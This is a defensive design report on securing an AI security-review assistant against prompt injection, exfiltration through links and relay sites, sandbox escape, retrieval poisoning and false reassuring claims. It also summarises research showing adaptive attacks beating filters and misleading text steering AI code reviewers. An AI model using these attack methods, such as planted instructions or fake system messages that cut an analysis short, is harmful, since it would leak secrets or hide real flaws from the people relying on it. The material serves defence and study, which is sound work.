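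Under these rules, reviewers lose clickable links and pictures. Seeing the diagram helps with a finding about a data flow, so Larkmoor's software can insert diagrams from the design document store by document number. The model supplies only the number, and the software builds the address. The same rules have to apply wherever people read the findings, including the tracker. Chat programs need particular care because many fetch a preview of any link in a message.

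### Allowing only listed destinations

A firewall can block every connection from the assistant's server except those to listed sites. Unlike a rule in the assistant's own software, it still works if that software has a bug. A content security policy can similarly limit which sites the browser loads images from. Someone has to maintain the lists, and a review stalls when the assistant needs a site that isn't on them.

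Permitted sites acted as relays in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks. Taler therefore advises companies to look for any permitted site that fetches addresses on request, as translation services, link previews and image search do. Sites where anyone can open an account are also risky, because an attacker can receive data there without a relay. Permitting a single address is much safer than permitting everything under a domain, which is what Microsoft did for SharePoint and Bing.

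Larkmoor can avoid most of this by downloading the necessary documentation every night. A separate program with a fixed list of addresses fetches manuals and public lists of known flaws, and the assistant searches the copies. The program has no access to design documents, so its requests can't reveal them. The copies may be a day old, which rarely matters for a design review. They are still untrusted, since an attacker could have changed the original pages, but the assistant has no web connection that a planted instruction could exploit.

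The hosted model still needs a connection to its provider. An attacker may have an account with the same provider, so allowing connections only to the provider's address isn't enough to stop documents from leaking. Larkmoor's software should make the connection, always with Larkmoor's access key, and the model should not be able to change the address or the key.

### Isolating code and generated files

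Some review assistants need to run code, for example to test whether a flaw in a program is real. The usual protection is a sandbox like the one that failed in ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the network block on that sandbox was documented. Four months earlier, Knight's *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026) had reported research in which a single Word document broke out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

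A company that needs code execution should put the sandbox on a machine that has no route to the internet and no credentials for other systems, so that a mistake in the sandbox exposes much less. The machine must also be unable to look up outside domain names, because a lookup sends the name to outside servers, and the name can contain data. Isolation requires a separate machine and is less convenient, since programs can't download the libraries they need.

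Generated files need the same care. In the ReLeak attack, the link took effect after Copilot had finished, when other software opened the document. Larkmoor's assistant files its findings as text rather than as Office documents, but the tracker, the virus scanner and the backup software handle those findings later. Larkmoor should check that none of them follows links.

### Approval by a person

For the few transfers that remain, the assistant's software can ask a reviewer for approval, but this takes time and attention. Suppose Larkmoor runs 10 reviews a day and each one opens 20 web pages. If every page needed approval, at 15 seconds each, the reviewers would spend 50 minutes a day on 200 requests. Nearly all of the requests would be harmless, so the reviewers would probably stop reading them.

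The reviewer must also see exactly what will leave. A summary written by the model can't be trusted, because the model may be following the attacker's instructions. Even the full address may not reveal a leak, because encoded data can look like the random characters in many ordinary addresses. None of the attacks on Rovo or Copilot had to get past an approval step, so they provide no evidence of how often people would catch such an attack.

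Approval is therefore best kept for rare cases. With the nightly copies in place, Larkmoor's reviewers might need an outside page once or twice a week. When that happens, a reviewer finds the page in an ordinary browser and pastes the relevant text into the review, which takes a few minutes. The assistant never makes a request to the outside site.

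## Preventing text in documents from acting as instructions

Even with the outward routes closed, a malicious ticket can still change what the assistant does inside the company, for example by getting it to close a finding. Training, marking and filters lower the odds that the model follows instructions in a ticket, but attackers who adapt to them usually get through. Larkmoor should therefore rely mainly on ordinary software that limits what the assistant can do once it has read untrusted text. These limits work even when the model follows a malicious instruction, but they also block some legitimate work and don't ensure that the assistant's summaries are accurate.

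### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, the flaw that let CodeWall's agent into Lilli's database. In both, an attacker supplies data that the system treats as a command. Developers can reliably prevent most SQL injection with parameterised queries. They write the command with an empty slot and send the value separately. The database parses the command before it fills the slot, so it can't treat the value as a command.

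David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because language models have no equivalent of the placeholder that keeps data separate from instructions in a parameterised query. A model predicts the next token from a single sequence that contains the system prompt, the reviewer's question and the customer's ticket. Developers can add markers to show where each begins, but the markers are tokens too, and only training makes the model respond to them. A sentence in the ticket can therefore influence the output in the same way as a sentence in the system prompt.

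The National Cyber Security Centre post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can't fix this flaw as they can in an ordinary confused deputy, so David C advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. The post also warns about timing, because SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

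People arguably have no firm boundary between instructions and data either, yet few clerks obey orders they find in a customer's letter. Better training might get models to ignore such orders too, but an attacker can send a model thousands of slightly different documents, and a wording that works once will often work again.

David C relays a design rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a customer's ticket, Larkmoor's assistant would have only the customer's rights, so it couldn't close a finding. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the assistant from filing findings.

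### Training, marking and filters

Some developers train models on examples with conflicting instructions, so that the models learn to follow the system prompt over the user and the user over a document. Larkmoor can get this protection by choosing a model trained this way or by fine-tuning a downloadable one.

Larkmoor can mark untrusted text itself. Spotlighting puts special markers in the context to separate trusted from untrusted text, and defines them for the model. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads the request last. Both add only a few tokens.

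A detection filter is a separate, usually smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe before the main model reads it. The EchoLeak attack got past one such filter. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters may also work poorly for a review assistant, because design documents and findings describe attacks. A filter will probably flag more harmless passages in them than in ordinary office mail, and if it removes those passages, the assistant may miss a threat.

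Other detectors rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document. If the model fails to repeat the key, the document has probably changed the model's behaviour. MELON runs the assistant once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise. If both runs produce the same tool call, an instruction in the document probably caused it.

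### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Developers mostly tested these defences against fixed collections of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 defences with attacks designed for each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models that need such defences. Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. The other ten target prompt injection.

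The automated attacks used a program that repeatedly proposed texts, ran them against the defended system, scored the results, and used the best texts to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful texts. In another, the attacking model was trained on the scores. When the defence was a filter, the program also received the filter's confidence score, so it could tell whether a change had helped. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

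| Defence against prompt injection | Method | Success of adapted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marking or repetition | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test | Every case tested |
| MELON | Secret test | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

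With fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign, figures a vendor could truthfully advertise. But on a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Many of the texts that fooled the filters looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a filter that blocked them would also block many real notes.

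The tests used different benchmarks, so the rates don't show which defence is best. They also assumed an attacker with a large budget and plenty of feedback. A customer who attacks Larkmoor through a ticket doesn't see a filter's score and may never learn whether the attack worked. That would slow an attacker down, but probably not stop a determined one, who could practise on their own copy of a public filter. The 76% success rate against MELON also came from an attack designed without any knowledge of the defence.

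The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones resist injection better. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says modern models are good at resisting obvious attempts, but that an agent only has to be wrong once for an attack to succeed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) leaves such defences out of its comparison because they offer no guarantee, citing the results of Nasr and colleagues.

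Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Larkmoor should mark untrusted text, which takes almost no effort, and choose a model trained to rank instructions. A filter is worth adding if it alerts a reviewer instead of silently deleting passages. These defenses don't justify giving the assistant any permission that would be dangerous if a customer had it.

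### Six patterns that limit the consequences

The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can reliably meet this standard. Their six patterns get closer to it by restricting what the agent can do.

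| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious ticket can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the model |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the content that a planned call sends or saves |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for the document that contains it |
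| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change the text that the reading model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Change the text that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the search, if a user pasted the ticket into the request |

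An action selector could list the open findings for the refund service, but it couldn't review a design. Map-reduce works well for answering the same question about each of the 120 documents in the refund project, such as whether a system relies on the refund service to check for a manager. But map-reduce would miss a flaw that appears only when someone reads two documents together.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, fits security review better. The model that reads the documents stores its result under a name, such as F for a draft finding. The planning model can ask ordinary software to file F without seeing the finding's text, so an instruction hidden in that text can't reach the planning model. The software replaces F with the text when it files the finding.

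### CaMeL: a fixed plan and permissions on data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't read any untrusted text at this point.
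2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, it calls a reading model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches two facts to every value: where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance checks these facts and allows or refuses the call.

The last step is necessary because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. Suppose the program looks up the refund service's owner in the design document and sends that person the finding. A ticket quoted in the document can't add a step to the program, but it might cause the reading model to return the wrong name. The policy can block the program from sending a finding to a recipient whose name came from untrusted text.

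The fixed plan is also CaMeL's main limitation. A reviewer can't ask it to read a design and then run whatever checks the design calls for, because the planning model must choose the checks before the document is opened. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that ordinary tool descriptions omit the output format, but describes adding it as a modest, one-time job.

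CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so a long review can fail at the last step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to analyse a plan before running it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, does this for part of the problem. It turns the plan into a model of every path the program could take and checks rules that cover the whole run. A rule for Larkmoor might be:

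Always(closed(finding) ⇒ approved(finding))

CaMeLoT rejects a plan before any tool runs if a path through the plan closes a finding without approval. It then shows the planning model the faulty path so the model can try again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model look at untrusted text, but restricts what it can do afterwards. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label with two parts. One part is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the other is the set of people who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter label:

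(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here t₁ ⊔ t₂ is U if either piece is untrusted. Larkmoor uses the same intersection rule, R₁ ∩ R₂, for findings drawn from several documents.

The software checks the labels before each tool call. For an action with serious consequences, it can require that both the decision to act and the details of the action come from trusted data. For an action that sends data, it can require that every recipient is allowed to read that data. The company chooses which rules apply to each tool.

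Like CaMeL, FIDES normally replaces untrusted text with a name, so the planning model doesn't see the text itself. The planning model can open the text if it needs to, but everything it does next then counts as untrusted, and the software blocks the more consequential tools. To avoid this, the planning model can have a reading model answer a narrow question about the text. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a company may decide to let the planning model act on it.

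That exception needs care in a security review. If the question is whether the refund program checks for a manager, an attacker can succeed by making the model's one-bit answer wrong.

### AgentDojo results and lost tasks

Researchers commonly test such systems with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as booking a trip or paying a bill, and 36 attacker goals. The benchmark places malicious text in the emails, files or web pages that the agent reads, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

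Costa and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o with a fixed attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES cut this to 21 with its label rules turned off, and to zero with them on. An ordinary agent with label rules also had none, so the guarantee comes from the rules. Hiding the text mainly helps the agent finish more of its work under them:

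| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

*Share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking*

Some of these losses are intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names that stood for hidden text. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

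The count of zero also depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES with its rules on, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and rejected them. One of their general reasons for rejecting a case was that the attack had changed some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. That is reasonable for an agent that books travel, but an attack on a security review can succeed just by changing what the review says.

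Kolluri and colleagues report that defences like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested CaMeL and another system-level defence, DRIFT, with five newer models. At most 6.4% of attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from 26.3% to 66.7%, depending on the model and the defence. The choice of model therefore greatly affects how many tasks are completed, even when the security doesn't depend on it.

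### What the guarantees assume

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted, and that the labels are correct. Their guarantees don't cover an intruder with a reviewer's account, because the software treats the intruder's requests as trusted. They also don't cover a tool whose description someone has tampered with, or ordinary mistakes by the model.

The secrecy guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. Take two versions of Larkmoor's data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the effect of one particular sequence of actions. FIDES guarantees that:

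if d₁ and d₂ look the same to an outsider, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂)

This prevents the assistant from copying a secret into something public, but an outsider could still learn from the assistant's choice of actions. If the assistant opened the bank's documentation only when a design had a flaw in its link to the bank, someone who could see that request would learn about the flaw. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would disable most useful tools. They also don't address leaks through timing and packet sizes, which Larkmoor reduces by turning off streaming.

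### Successors and early deployments

When a label rule blocks an action, the software can ask a person for approval instead of stopping. Later work tries to reduce the number of these requests. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the rules so it can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of untrusted text, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with an average of 19.2 approvals across the whole benchmark, while FIDES completed 75.7% with 36.8 approvals.

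Vouching for a whole text works better for a short email than for a 20-page design document. A reviewer could easily miss one sentence in a quoted ticket and, by approving the document, turn that sentence into a trusted instruction.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant figures for Larkmoor. It extends labels to the command line, where agents run programs and handle files. The tests used a recent model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and assumed that once malicious text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists. All 51 attacks succeeded with a permissive sandbox and no approvals, and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh.

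Flowsh completed all 24 runs of office tasks in which the data was trusted, public or both. When a task involved both untrusted data and confidential data, it completed only 6 of 27 runs without help. When a person could approve blocked actions, it completed 21, with about 2.5 approval requests per completed run. Nearly every review at Larkmoor combines untrusted and confidential data.

At that rate, 10 reviews a day would require about 25 approvals. Larkmoor's assistant would probably need fewer because it has fewer tools and no way to send data out. However, the figure of 21 completed runs is based on a perfect approver who refuses every malicious action and allows every other one. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding assistant approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as the number of requests grows.

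Companies can already try these designs. Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. The developer labels each source of data and states what each tool will accept. If the developer forgets to label a source, the software treats it as trusted and public. That is the most dangerous default, so Larkmoor should reverse it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for the technique in GitHub's command-line assistant and in GitHub's connector for AI tools. The connector labels text from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as trusted. Larkmoor instead labels all its design documents as untrusted, because an engineer might paste a customer's ticket into a private document, and the connector's rule would then label the customer's words as trusted.

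### A refund review with labels

Suppose a reviewer asks the assistant to summarise the refund design and file a finding if a check is missing. The design document quotes a ticket in which a customer complains about slow refunds. Hidden in the ticket is an instruction to close an older finding about the link to the bank. With labels, the review goes as follows:

1. The planning model, which runs on Larkmoor's own machines, sees only the reviewer's request. It plans to open the document, get a summary and a draft finding, compare the draft with the tracker, and file it if it is new.
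2. The software opens the document and labels it untrusted, with the security, refund and payments teams as its readers. The planning model sees only a name for it.
3. The hosted model reads the document. It has no tools, so even if it follows the customer's instruction, all it can do is write something misleading. The summary and the draft finding get the document's label.
4. A second model on Larkmoor's machines, also without tools, compares the draft with the tracker and answers "new" or "duplicate". Larkmoor allows the plan to continue on this one-bit answer.
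5. The software files the finding for the security and refund teams. The rule for filing allows untrusted text as long as everyone who can read the entry may read its sources, and both teams may.

Nothing in this plan closes a finding, so the customer's instruction has no effect. The instruction becomes dangerous if the reviewer asks for something vaguer, such as following up on everything the document raises. The planning model then has to open the document, which makes the model's context untrusted. If the model follows the ticket and tries to close the older finding, the software blocks the call, because Larkmoor's rule for closing a finding requires a trusted context. The reviewer gets a message naming the finding and reporting that the assistant tried to close it after reading untrusted text.

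If the ticket instead leads the assistant to try to file the refund flaw where all 600 engineers can read it, the software blocks that too, because most of those engineers aren't allowed to read the document. It would block the call even in a trusted context.

Larkmoor lets the assistant file new findings after it reads untrusted text. A malicious ticket could therefore fill the tracker with false alarms, but those are easier to notice and undo than the removal of a finding.

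Now suppose the ticket contains no instruction, only a claim that Larkmoor's support team confirmed that the refund program checks for a manager every time. The claim is false, but the hosted model can't verify it. The model repeats the claim in the summary and doesn't draft a finding about the missing check. The flaw stays in the refund service even though every label is correct and every action is permitted.

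Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email causes the reading model to produce an empty summary. They point out that a company can require trusted content as well as a trusted decision. At Larkmoor, where almost every document is untrusted, a person would then have to approve every summary and finding, and might well approve a plausible false one. An improvement that takes less work is to label quoted tickets separately from the rest of the document. The summary can then show that the claim about the manager check came from a customer, so the reviewer knows to look for the check in the design or the code.

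## Protecting the security findings from manipulation

A customer's false claim that the refund program always checks for a manager can keep a real flaw out of Larkmoor's tracker, even when every filter and label rule works. Larkmoor should therefore not let a reassuring statement in a document remove or downgrade a finding until software or a person has confirmed it. Reviewers will spend some of their time checking the many statements that turn out to be true.

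### Omissions, false findings and bad fixes

Manipulation can make the assistant omit a real weakness, report a false one or recommend a bad fix. An omission is the hardest to notice. A false finding mostly wastes time, though a supplier could use one to make a competitor's product look unsafe.

A bad fix can be worse than an omitted finding. Suppose the assistant correctly reports that the refund program doesn't check for a manager, but recommends a stricter check in the web form. The refund team makes the change and closes the finding. A clerk can still send a request straight to the program, but the tracker now lists the flaw as repaired.

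In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) gave 51 false bug reports to an AI system that repairs software automatically. In 90% of cases, the system produced the change the attacker wanted. Some of the reports were only meant to waste effort, but others got the system to undo an earlier security repair. The best filter for incoming reports blocked 47% of them, and checks on the finished changes worked in 58% of cases, often with human help. Larkmoor's assistant only proposes fixes, so an engineer has a chance to notice a bad one while making the change.

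### Why a false claim works without an instruction

A model that reviews a design often has only the documents as evidence. If the refund design includes a statement that another system checks every request, the model can accept the statement, ignore it or report it as unverified. It is usually right to accept it, because most statements in design documents are true, and doubting all of them would produce a long list of useless findings.

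*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false claims about code from prompt injection, because a false claim changes how the model weighs the evidence but leaves its instructions alone. The study tested six models on 247 files with known vulnerabilities, first with a neutral request and then with one stating that the code was free of the type of flaw it contained. With the false claim, detection rates fell from 97.2% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini, from 97.4% to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only from 95.7% to 88.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

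The high starting rates overstate the models' ability to detect bugs, because with the neutral request, five of the six models also flagged at least 88% of the repaired files. Some of those alerts, however, pointed to other real bugs. The false statement was also in the request itself, and a model has more reason to trust a request than a document.

### Misleading text in security logs

Attackers write part of the evidence in security logs. When someone probes a website, for example, the log records the address they requested and the username they tried. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added misleading text to such fields and had a model classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested four kinds of text against four levels of protection on each task, using 120 malicious entries for each of the 48 combinations.

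The table compares no protection with constrained output, which limits the model to fixed labels or templates.

| Task and protection | Direct commands | False claims of authority | Imitated formatting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification, none | 0% | 68% | 17% |
| Classification, constrained output | 0% | 33% | 16% |
| Summary, none | 7% | 49% | 96% |
| Summary, constrained output | 0% | 24% | 38% |
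| Recommendation, none | 9% | 34% | 39% |
| Recommendation, constrained output | 1% | 20% | 10% |

*Attack success rate*

Direct commands never got a malicious entry classified as harmless at any level of protection, so a company that tests its assistant only with direct commands would get a misleadingly good result. The fourth kind of text, disguised as encoded data, also failed on every task.

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. When text that imitated the log's formatting corrupted a summary, the model almost always left out the attack or played it down rather than calling it harmless outright. A monitor that looks for the word "benign" would therefore have missed nearly all of these cases.

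The study tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on synthetic logs. That model was also the most easily swayed of the six that Alexopoulos and colleagues compared, so the percentages are probably too high for current models. Such figures also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, built from earlier published results, predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in unprotected classification, but none succeeded against the real model. A free-text summary probably still gives an attacker more room to manipulate the output than a fixed choice does, but the study can't confirm this for newer models.

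### Known flaws that passed code review

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two products that review code changes, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code and the specialised review service CodeRabbit. They took 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects, undid each fix, and submitted the result as an ordinary change. They then added persuasive explanations and revised them after each rejection.

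| What the reviewer received | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code with a neutral description | 1 | 3 |
| Code with a persuasive explanation | 8 | 7 |
| The same after up to ten revisions | 17 | 15 |
| Revised version, description withheld | 5 | 11 |
| Revised version, description, commit message and comments withheld | 1 | 3 |

*Vulnerable changes that got past review; the fourth row includes three unclear verdicts*

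In total, 32 of the 33 vulnerabilities got through. When the researchers resubmitted the accepted changes, Claude Code accepted them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. Stock claims of authority did not help the attacker and sometimes raised suspicion. Withholding all the accompanying text returned the results to their original level.

These attackers could run the reviewer as often as they liked, at less than $2 per attempt. Larkmoor engineers can also get repeated feedback, unlike customers who write tickets, because engineers can use the assistant to check their own designs before a review. An engineer facing a deadline could keep rewording the document until the finding disappeared. Larkmoor should therefore save every draft with its findings and show the human reviewer which findings disappeared between drafts and what the engineer had changed.

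Newer models do better, but they still miss flaws. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that three AI reviewers caught 85–91% of 1,088 vulnerabilities that AI attackers had hidden in code, and that a reviewer from a second vendor caught 69% of what Claude Sonnet 5 missed. Larkmoor can get some of the benefit of a second reviewer without showing its documents to another company by also using the downloadable model on its own machines to review the design. The benefit may be smaller for designs, since both models would read the same false claim.

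How often a reviewer identifies a flaw despite a deceptive description also depends on the type of flaw. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) submitted about 1,000 vulnerable changes with deceptive descriptions. Reviewers built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named the real flaw more than 80% of the time when it was an SQL or code injection. For one kind of memory error, they did so only 30% and 20% of the time, respectively. These scores describe hard cases, because the reviewers' instructions didn't mention security and the test left out changes that two smaller models had both rejected.

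### From logs and code to design documents

There seems to be no published test of deliberately misleading a model during threat modelling. The closest is *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), which had five models turn industrial supplier documents into safety summaries, inspection reports and similar records. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded. A Claude Sonnet model, which the paper calls both 4.6 and 5, never followed text that told it to override its instructions, but it accepted falsified facts in 45% of trials. GPT-4o accepted them in every trial.

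Those attacks still told the model to change a fact, so they don't measure what happens when a document contains a false statement but no instruction. The other three models were small, which raised the average.

Small changes to a prompt's wording, spacing or line breaks can also change how a model classifies threats, according to *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026). This isn't evidence of an attack, but a model that is sensitive to such changes is probably also susceptible to deliberate manipulation.

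The evidence from code applies only partly to designs. A code reviewer can ignore the description and still examine the code, which is why withholding the text worked so well. A design document is itself a description, so if Larkmoor withheld the refund team's explanation of its system, the assistant would have nothing to review. Larkmoor therefore has to separate the claims that describe the system from the claims that it is safe, and check the safety claims against something else.

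### Poisoned reference documents

The assistant also reads documents that aren't under review, such as Larkmoor's security standards and the nightly copies of public manuals. An attacker can poison this reference store by adding or changing a passage, which works only if searches retrieve the passage and it leads the model to a wrong conclusion. If an attacker adds a false exemption from permission checks to the standard for internal interfaces, it could affect every review that retrieves it, whereas a false sentence in the refund design mainly affects reviews of the refund service.

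*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, lists an insider or someone with stolen credentials who alters the data used for retrieval. *ARBITRA* (2026) considers subtler tampering with shared reports on attackers' methods. An attacker might mix in passages from unrelated reports, or reword a report so that software no longer recognises the technique it describes. This kind of deception predates language models. The makers of the 2018 malware Olympic Destroyer built it to resemble another group's work.

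The document under review can also influence which references the assistant sees. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested false comments in code against a detector that looks up similar past flaws. In half of the successful attacks, the search no longer returned the past flaw that had led the detector to the right answer.

Larkmoor keeps its standards in a separate store that only the security team can edit, and each change needs a second person's approval. The software chooses the standards by the type of system, so every review of a payment system gets the payment standard, whatever the design document says. The copies of public manuals remain untrusted, so the assistant can use them as a reason to add a finding but not to drop one.

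### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Some attackers already write text to mislead AI analysis tools. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals data from Macs and contains 38 fake system messages. The messages imitate those an AI analysis tool might receive from its own software about expired logins, full disks and failed operations. They are meant to make the tool abandon or shorten its analysis. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea.

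Check Point Research described an earlier sample in 2025, a half-finished Windows program that contained a single instruction to the AI analyst. SentinelLABS examined Gaslight's code without running it and doesn't report that the messages fooled any tool, so Gaslight shows what attackers are trying but not how well it works.

A design document could contain similar messages. If a review of the refund service stopped early, someone might mistake the lack of findings for a clean result. Larkmoor's software therefore marks a review as complete only when the assistant has returned an answer for every component on the list. The software produces error reports from its own records, never from the model's text.

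### A false claim that an interface is internal

Suppose the refund design wrongly says that the refund program's interface is internal, so only the web form can call it, when the company also plans to let shops' till software send refund requests over the internet. If the claim were true, a clerk couldn't send a request straight to the program, and the missing manager check would matter much less. An engineer might have written the claim to get through review, or copied it from an older plan in which it was true. Honest mistakes are probably more common than attacks, and the same protections catch both.

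The document store records who wrote each sentence and when, and the software attaches this record to the passage. Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping the origin of text visible throughout the interface and having the model cite specific evidence whenever it judges something harmless. The reviewer can then see a refund engineer added the sentence three days before the review. This doesn't prove the sentence is false, and an intruder with the engineer's password would appear under the engineer's name.

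A reading model then extracts the facts into fixed fields. It can fill in the values, but only other software or a reviewer can set the status.

| Fact | Value | Source | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager check in the web form | Present | Refund design | Unverified |
| Manager check in the refund program | None described | Refund design | Open question |
| Who can call the refund program | Only the web form | Refund design, sentence added three days before review | Contradicted by the design of the till software |

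Fixed fields alone wouldn't be enough, since 38% of the attacks that imitated the log's formatting corrupted summaries even under constrained output. The fields help mainly because they separate a claim from the wording that makes it persuasive, and because software can compare them across the 120 documents in the review. This comparison revealed the contradiction in the last row. If only the refund design had mentioned the interface, the status would have been "unverified".

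### Reviewing the design without its reassurances

Wu and Nita-Rotaru found little benefit from the simpler defense of telling the model not to trust such claims. Their false comments fooled four detectors in 91–100% of cases. After they told the detectors to rely only on the code, the attacks still succeeded more than 93% of the time against three of them and 42% of the time against the fourth.

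Removing claims that the code didn't support worked much better. When a separate model removed them before the code reached the detector, fewer than 3% of the attacks succeeded. The test reused comments written for the unprotected detectors, so an attacker who adapted to the filter might succeed more often, as attackers did against the prompt injection filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. The detectors also ran on small or older models.

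Wu and Nita-Rotaru also had the detectors judge the code without comments before showing them the comments. All attacks on one detector then failed. Against another detector, in which several agents debate each verdict, 96% of attacks still succeeded because the later debate could overturn the first judgement.

Larkmoor's assistant therefore reviews each design twice. In the first pass, the software leaves out statements that something is safe, internal or checked elsewhere, and the assistant reports that the refund program lacks a manager check. In the second pass, the assistant reads the full document. It can add findings and notes, but it can't remove or downgrade a finding from the first pass. It therefore keeps the refund finding at its original severity and adds a note that the design describes the interface as internal and that another document contradicts this.

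The software will sometimes miss a reassurance, and the assistant will then see it in the first pass. Larkmoor will also get more false alarms, because some interfaces really are internal.

### Checking claims against code and fixed rules

Once a system exists, its code and configuration are better evidence than its documents. *ATLAS* (2026), a system for checking chip designs, gives a model the design documents and a summary made from the chip's source code. The summary can reveal important parts the documents don't mention.

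Comments in code are also just claims, so the check has to ignore them. CodeRabbit once approved a vulnerable change because it searched for a protective function by name and found the name in a comment. Software that parses the code can distinguish comments from the code that runs.

The refund service has no code yet, so Larkmoor turns the claim that only the web form can reach the refund program into a condition for launch. The condition has to stay in the tracker until the code arrives, which may be weeks after the review, as it often was at Dropbox. Before launch, a separate program reads the network settings and reports every route to the interface. It would find the route from the tills and block the launch.

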